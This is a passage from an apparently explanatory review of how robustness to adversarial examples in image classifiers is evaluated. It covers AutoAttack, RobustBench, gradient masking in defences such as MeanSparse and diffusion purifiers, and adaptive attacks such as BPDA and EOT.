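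Transfer also depends on how much the source and target have in common. The study's most striking result is for purifiers, which try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. Attacks made through one purifier succeeded against eight others 79.5% of the time at 4/255 (the published average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier). But the same ResNet-50 classified the images in every case, so the attacker already had the target's classifier and lacked only its purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that sharing the classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks made through a simple averaging filter succeeded less than 10% of the time against several of the purifiers. That shows that the choice of purifier matters, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against a different classifier. Among adversarially trained classifiers, where the source and target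 are separate models, PGD attacks succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average.

Testing every combination of source model, target model and budget keeps the conclusion from depending on one choice. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which studies models for medical images, tested seven attacks on four datasets at five budgets, using three vision transformers and four convolutional networks. Each model served as both source and target within its own family, giving 3,500 combinations. In 980 of these, the source and target are the same model, which leaves 2,520 tests of transfer. The paper did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, which can be much harder. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time and the transformer ViT 14.5% of the time.

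## Comparing defences with a standard set of attacks

AttackBench compares attacks by running all of them on the same models. To compare defences, an evaluator can run the same attacks on every model. Researchers proposing a new defence have often chosen the attack themselves, along with its step size, loss and number of iterations, and a poor choice makes their defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences.

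### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. With a fixed step size, extra iterations of PGD bring little, because the loss soon levels off. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value across its whole permitted range, and halves the step when progress stalls. It checks progress at set points, which in a run of 100 iterations fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

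- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

There are 19 steps between iterations 22 and 41, so 14 successful steps would trigger the first condition and 15 would not. After halving the step, APGD returns to the best point it has found. In a longer run the checks are further apart, so the search has more time to explore before it narrows. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

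The first version of APGD in AutoAttack uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network's scores are far apart. A defence can cause this, even by accident. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The network's probability for that class is 0.87. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

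The second version uses a loss that rescaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). "Logits" are the raw scores z, and the loss is

DLR = −(z_true − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third),

where z_rival is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it is −200/400, which is still −0.5. The loss is the same at every input, so its gradient is the same too. Adding a constant to all the scores makes no difference either, because it cancels in both subtractions.

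AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which replaces z_rival with the score of one chosen wrong class and slightly adjusts the denominator. It targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting can make the attack much stronger. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 48.41% accuracy against the untargeted form with five restarts, but 35.93% against the targeted form.

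The third attack is FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). It is a minimum-norm attack, so it counts as successful only if the distance it finds is within the budget. The original approximates the boundaries with all the other classes at each step, which takes too much memory on ImageNet. AutoAttack's version considers the boundary with one class at a time, again for nine classes.

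*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the fourth attack, which uses no gradients. It picks a square of pixels at a random position, changes it by the full budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule during the search (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). The attack needs only the network's scores, so it still works when a defence hides its gradients.

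The gradient attacks run for 100 iterations per target, and Square runs for 5,000 queries. For an image that withstands every attack, the APGD runs take about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, and Square takes another 5,000 forward passes. These figures exclude FAB. AttackBench allows 2,000 passes in total.

### Why an image must survive all four

AutoAttack reports union accuracy, which counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, since one success shows that the image is vulnerable. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. This saves time without changing the result.

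The table shows why one attack isn't enough. It gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's tests, under each of four attacks separately and under all four together. The budget is 8/255, except for the level-set and k-winners defences, where it is 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
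| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

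The three gradient attacks agree to within half a point against ordinary adversarial training, but they fail on different defences elsewhere. APGD with cross-entropy barely affects the level-set defence, which has vanishing gradients. FAB fails on every image against the k-winners network, where Square does better than any gradient attack. APGD with the DLR loss is the most dependable. Across the deterministic models in the study, the robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack, whereas the worst-case gap for each of the other three was at least 59 points.

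Even where one attack is clearly the best, adding the others lowers robust accuracy further. Bilateral adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 31.19% against FAB alone and 29.35% against all four attacks together, so the other three succeed on 184 of the 10,000 test images where FAB fails.

Randomised defences need a different rule because a network whose output varies may get an image wrong by chance. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, repeated the evaluation five times, and used the attack that did best on average for each image.

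### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the published figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, and came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. In all nine tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the published one, by more than 10 points in seven.

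The errors were large enough to change the order of the defences. In the published figures, bilateral adversarial training was more robust than the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 58.6% compared with 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, it was much less robust than PGD adversarial training, at 29.35% compared with 44.04%.

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and for a few models a proof also gives a lower bound. The most robust MNIST network in the study had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.32% certified accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. In both cases, AutoAttack missed at most a small share of the vulnerable images. However, both networks were trained to be easy to verify, and they may also be easier than most to attack thoroughly.

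### RobustBench's tasks and rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this evaluation into a permanent leaderboard. Each ranking has a fixed dataset, norm and perturbation budget. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 at 0.5 in ℓ2, 38 for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255 in ℓ∞. Separate rankings for common corruptions use plain average accuracy.

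Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. Some defences round the input to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero and leaves only weaker attacks that work without it.
- The network gives the same output each time for the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also makes robust accuracy itself harder to define.
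- The network does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible, and each defence of this kind tends to need its own attack.

Authors must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves. RobustBench lists models without weights only temporarily and marks them as unverified.

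AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some models that meet all three conditions. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one, so it shouldn't find many errors that the white-box attacks missed. AutoAttack therefore flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square, its black-box attack, lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The k-winners defence prompted this rule. Square cut its robust accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.50%, and the accuracy fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square 30 times instead of once.

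The leaderboard has a separate column for such findings, the best known robust accuracy. It gives the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained within the threat model, whether the result comes from AutoAttack, the defence's own paper or an outside group. This column is the better estimate of robustness because it's the tighter upper bound.

### A lead that disappeared on CIFAR-100

Accuracy under AutoAttack and best known accuracy can rank defences differently. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.78%, followed by a WideResNet-70-16 trained on synthetic images, with 42.67%. By best known accuracy, the WideResNet leads with 42.66% to MeanSparse's 42.25%, and RobustBench ranks the WideResNet first.

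Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a simple operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. Before each activation function, the operation replaces any value a close to its channel's average μ with the average itself:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a otherwise,

where σ is the channel's standard deviation and α sets the width of the band. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, the values 1.9 and 2.2 both become 2, while 2.5 passes through unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average tell the network little about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. However, the output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. A gradient attack gets no information about how to push a value out of the band, even if doing so would cause an error.

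The lower figure for MeanSparse comes from running APGD with a usable gradient in place of the zero one. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the WideResNet it is compared with is the network to which Amini and colleagues added their operation. The same happened with two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench.

| Dataset and network | Alone, AutoAttack | Alone, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
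|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In all three cases the apparent gain turns into a small loss. The final gap on CIFAR-100 is only 41 of 10,000 test images, and all these figures are upper bounds, so a better attack on the plain network could reverse the order again. The results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, without proving that it does harm.

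Amini and colleagues knew that their operation, MeanSparse, masks gradients, and they checked whether this caused problems. On a small CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalised changes the operation would block. It lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the plain network's 51.56%. Neither check was strong enough. Square was a much weaker attack on this network than APGD, which left accuracy at 50.37%, so a gain against Square is weak evidence of robustness to the strongest attacks. The warning flag has the same limitation, because it depends on Square finding what the gradient attacks miss.

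### The best results so far

The WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 by best known accuracy, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 re-evaluation had 59.53% robust accuracy. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse, which ranks second by best known accuracy.

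ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard, scores higher under AutoAttack than the WideResNet-94-16 but lower than MeanSparse. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report that it reaches 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. They describe the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but their baseline is a model at 71.07%, and ViT-L/2 leads the WideResNet-94-16 by 1.26 points.

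On ImageNet at 4/255, Amini and colleagues reported a record robust accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack in June 2024, by adding MeanSparse to Liu and colleagues' Swin-L network, which scored 59.56% without it. That 2.56-point gain needs the same test as the others, since replacing the gradient lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points on the CIFAR networks. The plain Swin-L is the safer reference. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) still used it as one of its main robust ImageNet models.

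### What a fixed test gains and loses

A fixed test makes results from different papers comparable, and small departures from it matter. To save time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out the FAB attack and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard, which is more than the 0.38-point gap between fourth and fifth place on CIFAR-10. A random quarter of the images also gives a sampling error of about 0.8 points at 70% accuracy. The paper tested its baselines in the same way, so its own comparisons are fair, but its scores shouldn't be compared with the leaderboard's.

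Using a standard set of attacks also prevents defenders from choosing a poor step size or too few iterations, and it takes little labour. Adaptive attacks usually find more adversarial examples, but someone has to design one for each defence, and experts may differ in how well they do this. RobustBench therefore treats standard and adaptive attacks as complementary.

The main drawback is that defences can become fitted to the test, even without bad intent. Amini and colleagues chose the width of their band by looking for the highest accuracy under APGD, an attack that is part of AutoAttack itself. Such a search favours settings that hide gradients from APGD as much as settings that make the network robust. Another CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench added a neural ODE, a layer defined by a differential equation, to an existing network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once the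 attackers also used adversarial examples made on the original network, which scored 66.56% by itself.

Only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models have a best known accuracy more than a percentage point below their AutoAttack result: two MeanSparse models, the neural ODE model and the k-winners model. But for many of the others, the two figures may agree only because nobody has designed an attack specifically for them.

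The entry rules also exclude some serious defences. Randomised smoothing breaks the rule against randomness, although it comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules when reliable standard attacks exist for the excluded types. Until then, the absence of a randomised or iterative defence from the ranking is not evidence that it is weak.

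The ranking also applies to only one perturbation budget. In tests by Amini and colleagues on a small CIFAR-10 network, a wide MeanSparse band raised accuracy under APGD at 8/255 from 49.12% to 51.36%, but lowered it at 1/255 from 81.10% to 79.60%, mostly because clean accuracy had fallen. A user who expects very small perturbations would choose a different model from the one ranked higher on the leaderboard. Robustness curves for the leading models would show their accuracy across a range of budgets.

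### Separating the method from data, size and compute

RobustBench ranks trained models, while most researchers want to show that a training method is better. A model can rank higher because it uses more training images, a larger network or more computing time.

Extra training data has a large effect on accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists one 2020 method twice with the same architecture, a WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 65.88% with extra training images and 57.20% without. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 36.88% and 30.03%. A worse method trained with extra data could therefore score several points higher than the version trained without it.

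The leaderboard's column for extra data does not count synthetic images, which are produced by a generative model. Only a note under the paper's title mentions the 300 million synthetic images used to train the leading CIFAR-10 model. Synthetic images can matter as much as real ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. This rose to 73.77% when 90% of the training images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones.

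Network size also affects accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists four versions of a 2021 method that all used a million synthetic images. Their accuracy under AutoAttack rises with size, from 56.66% for a PreActResNet-18 to 60.75% for a WideResNet-28-10, 64.25% for a WideResNet-70-16 and 64.64% for a WideResNet-106-16.

Training time adds to this, as Wu and colleagues' transformers show. The last column below estimates training time from the speeds they report, relative to the first row, which is set to 1.

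| Network | Epochs | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | 1 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% | 3 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 72.17% | 3.3 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% | 16 |

The paper's title credits the architecture, and the closest comparison favours it by 0.62 points. After 2,000 epochs, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69%, while ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% with a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image. The headline result is another 3.66 points higher, but it came with a larger network and about 16 times the training time, and nobody gave the WideResNet the same increase.

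A paper that proposes a defence should therefore report the number of real and synthetic training images, the number of parameters, the computation per image, the number of epochs and the number of attack steps per training update. The best control is to retrain the strongest rival method with the same resources and tuning effort. Wu and colleagues did this for one factor, the optimiser, which is the rule that updates the weights. They had replaced the usual optimiser with a newer one called Lion, so they also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with Lion. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.42%, compared with 67.31% for the published version, so the optimiser is unlikely to explain the difference between the architectures.

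## Attacking the particular defence and checking that the attack worked

Testing with a fixed set of attacks overestimates the robustness of any defence that happens to block all of them. MeanSparse lost its lead only when attackers replaced its zero gradient with a usable one, which AutoAttack doesn't do. In an adaptive attack, the attacker makes such changes deliberately to defeat a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues call testing with adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. In their view, a defence must at least withstand attackers who don't know about it, but doing so is no evidence that it will withstand later attacks.

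The work has five stages:

1. State the claim. It needs an accuracy, a norm and budget, and a list of what the attacker knows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 with full white-box access. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker usually knows their distribution but not the values drawn.
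2. Find the part that blocks the attack. The evaluator reads the paper and the code and asks which components have no useful gradient, add randomness or reject inputs.
3. Attack the whole system, including any step that cleans the image and any detector that can refuse it.
4. Tune the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random draws.
5. Check the attack with tests whose outcome is known in advance, and go back to the second stage if one of them fails.

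Comparing attacks with one another requires giving them equal computation, but testing a defence does not. Athalye and colleagues point out that one model is not more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on it rather than one.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking means that following the gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples, although they still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause it. Gradients may be missing or wrong because a step isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. They may change from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. They may also vanish or explode during backpropagation through a very long computation. Defenders often cause these problems unintentionally.

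Rounding is a simple example of the first problem. Suppose a defence rounds each of two pixel values to the nearest tenth, giving r₁ and r₂, and the classifier then computes the score 4r₁ − 3r₂ − 0.6. The classification is correct if the score is positive. The image (0.52, 0.32) rounds to (0.5, 0.3) and scores 0.5. A tiny change to either pixel doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image.

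Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this by using two versions of the troublesome step. The forward pass runs the real one. The backward pass uses a smooth function that resembles it, and for rounding the function that returns its input unchanged is close enough. Its derivative is 1, so the attacker gets the classifier's own gradient, (4, −3), and knows to lower the first pixel and raise the second. With a budget of 0.08 and steps of 0.02, the attack goes as follows:

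| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0.32) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.34) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.36) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.38) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.40) | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 |

Two of the four steps achieve nothing, which is typical of BPDA. It usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its approximate gradient is slightly wrong. The forward pass must keep the real defence. If the attacker uses the smooth version in both the forward and backward passes, the attack targets a different model. Athalye and colleagues found this second approach useless against one defence and many times less effective against another.

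For random defences the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws r of the defence's randomness:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(x; rᵢ).

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 3, −1, 2, −2 and 3 in five draws. A single draw has the wrong sign two times in five, but the average is 1, which has the right sign. Averaging over four times as many draws halves the remaining noise but requires four times as many passes.

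When a defence relies on a long computation, the attacker can sometimes use a third remedy, a change of variable. For example, if the defence replaces each image with the nearest one a generative model can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs without needing a gradient through the replacement step.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The table lists some of the results. The budget is 0.031 in ℓ∞, except for the input transformations, where it is a small ℓ2 distance.

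| Defence | Remedy | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The original paper reported that adversarial examples made on a different model cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. This suggested that the white-box attack was weak, because an attacker with full access to the network should never do worse than one without it. Combining the encoding with adversarial training also did harm. The combined network kept 30% accuracy,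 compared with 47% for PGD adversarial training alone, probably because it had trained against a weak attack.

The designers of random resizing dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible" and instead tested a small fixed set of resizings. Their adversarial examples overfitted to that set. Athalye and colleagues drew new resizings during the attack. Their adversarial examples reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

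The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and their published claims held up.

After this, researchers who proposed new defences began to run adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from major conferences and broke them all, although nearly all the defences had been published with an adaptive attack. The original authors accepted the results in twelve cases and didn't reply in the other. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to cover different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate the share of all defences that would break, but they reported every defence they had selected.

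The successful attacks required no new techniques. They were simpler than those in the original papers, and were usually gradient descent on a better loss. Authors had typically taken an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence and run it on their own defence without considering what needed to change.

An attack can fail because of its loss, even if the search maximises that loss perfectly. Suppose a defence rejects any image whose detector score d exceeds 0.5, and let m be the amount by which a wrong class beats the correct one. If the attack maximises m − d, an image with m = 5 and d = 0.9 has a loss of 4.1, while one with m = 1 and d = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6. The search therefore chooses the first image, which the detector rejects, although the second would have succeeded. Maximising the smaller of m and 0.5 − d avoids this mistake, because that value is positive only for images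 that fool the classifier and pass the detector. It is −0.4 for the first image and 0.1 for the second. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, which is not true of m − d.

Another way to attack a detector is to pick an ordinary image of a different class and perturb the input until its features at some inner layer match that image's. This leaves the detector little evidence that the input is adversarial. When a defence has many parts, breaking one or two is often enough to defeat it.

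### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, let defenders build defences that are harder to attack. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out any adversarial pattern, then removes the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The attacker has to handle both the randomness and the long computation, and the values needed for the full gradient don't fit in memory.

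The usual solution is to store only the intermediate images and recompute each step when the backward pass reaches it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. Rounding could make the recomputed steps use slightly different time values from the original steps. Some attacks averaged over too few random draws. Other code dropped part of the gradient for purifiers that use the incoming image to guide noise removal.

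Correct gradients alone lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a published 62.11% to 48.05%. In this test, each adversarial image was still purified only once. *ADBM* (2024) had already reported a similar figure, 45.83%, using full gradients and many draws.

The larger drop comes from purifying each image several times. Suppose the defence misclassifies an adversarial image in 10% of purifications. In a single trial, the defence will probably classify the image correctly and be counted as robust to it. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the attack almost never works. The next table gives Kassis and colleagues' results for both cases, at 8/255.

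| Attack on DiffPure | Correct in all ten purifications | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Full gradient, earlier code | 36.91% | Not tested |
| Full gradient, corrected code | 17.19% | 39.45% |

Which column applies depends on whether an attacker can try again. A login system may block someone after a few failures, but a spammer can resend a message indefinitely. The first row also shows the risk of relying on BPDA, which supplies an approximate gradient when the true one isn't available. Here the true gradient works much better. Against majority voting, an evaluator who stopped at BPDA would have overestimated the defence by 33 points. The tests used 256 images, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points, far too small to explain such gaps.

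Errors in gradients can also make a complicated attack look necessary. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already objected to testing only one purification. They argued that averaging over all purifications blurs the gradient, and designed an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable ones. When Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy under majority vote was 38.28%, only three correctly classified images fewer than under the plain attack. Against a second purifier, DiffHammer was less effective than the plain attack, reducing accuracy to 25.39% rather than 16.8%.

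MimicDiffusion is the most extreme case. This purifier generates its output from pure noise, using the input image only as a guide, and its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The gradient reaches the image only through the guidance, and earlier code ignored that path. With the gradient restored, 2.73% of images were classified correctly in all 128 purifications. That test is very strict, since an image that fails 3% of the time passes it only about one time in fifty. But even by majority vote, accuracy was only 25.78%.

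Kassis and colleagues then replaced the norm budget with a limit on LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity. Their attack makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which random noise doesn't easily cover up. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.13%, even under majority vote. The attack falls outside the threat model of 8/255 in ℓ∞, but it matters to someone deciding whether to rely on purification.

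Researchers disagree somewhat about why purification works as well as it does. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attacked purifiers with the random values known in advance, and concluded that purifiers evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove adversarial patterns. Kassis and colleagues emphasise that the attack can steer the diffusion model itself into producing misleading images. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, majority voting should help only partly.

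Newer purifiers have again scored highly. *TARO* (2026) keeps 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the smooth attack, which reduces two standard purifiers to zero. But that attack was designed in response to earlier purifiers, and TARO cleans images differently, by optimisation. MimicDiffusion's original score was just as high. Until someone designs an attack for TARO and checks its gradients, 90.10% is best treated as a loose upper bound on its robustness.

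### Tests with a known outcome

Evaluators can tell a strong defence from a faulty attack by running tests in which a working attack must produce a known result. This table lists the main tests from Carlini and colleagues' checklist.

| Test | Result if the attack works | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Success reaches 100% | The search is stuck or the code is wrong |
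| Increase the budget | Success rises and never falls | Badly chosen steps |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays about the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare with a single-step attack | The iterative attack does better | The search is stuck near its start |
| Compare with black-box and transfer attacks | The white-box attack does better | Masked gradients |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per image | They find nothing new | Masked gradients |
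| Fix the defence's random values | The attack succeeds | A fault unrelated to randomness |
| Remove the defence but keep its other changes to the model | The attack succeeds | One of those changes is blocking the attack |

The first test doesn't always need an unlimited budget. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, so accuracy above chance at that budget proves that the attack failed.

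Evaluators need to compare white-box and black-box attacks image by image. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images and a black-box attack succeeds on 40, including 15 that the white-box attack missed. The white-box attack has the higher total, as expected, but those 15 images show that it can be improved.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that took a million. More steps should never make an attack less successful. If they do, the code may be returning the last point of the search even though an earlier one succeeded.

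Passing all of these tests doesn't prove that an attack is good, and the checklist is presented as neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to papers that treat five such warning signs, taken from Athalye and colleagues, as a conclusive test for hidden gradients. They were concerned with defences that add noise inside the network, but DiffPure has the same problem. The DiffPure paper reports much better accuracy under Square, run separately, than under its adaptive attacks, and takes this to show that gradient masking wasn't an issue. But black-box attacks like Square do badly on random defences, as Carlini and colleagues had warned three years earlier, so this result was almost certain whether or not gradients were masked.

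### Looking inside the attack

The tests above compare final results. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examine how an attack searches for adversarial examples and suggest a fix for each of six faults.

| Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more on average within a distance of 0.001 | EOT |
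| The search found an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best point found |
| The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

The measure for the fourth sign is the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps divided by the total improvement. If this ratio is at least 1%, the attack should continue. For example, if the attacker is minimising a loss that falls from 4.0 to 1.0, and it falls from 1.06 to 1.00 in the last ten steps, the ratio is 0.06/3 = 2%, so the attack should continue.

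The third sign turned up in widely used software. At the time, the PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the last point of the search, whether or not it was adversarial.

Pintor and colleagues tried the method on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The figures are robust accuracies.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
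|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Most of the repairs were small. For ensemble diversity, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 was enough. The attack on the k-winners network needed an average over 2,000 nearby points, corrected code and more steps. Two warning signs remained, so 9% is probably still too high. The JPEG defence had looked strong because it was tested with examples made against the network without the compression, in the hope that they would transfer.

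The two APGD attacks give very different results on three of the defences, and neither is always better. On deep neural rejection, which refuses suspicious images, the DLR loss fails because all the scores become nearly equal, so its denominator is close to zero.

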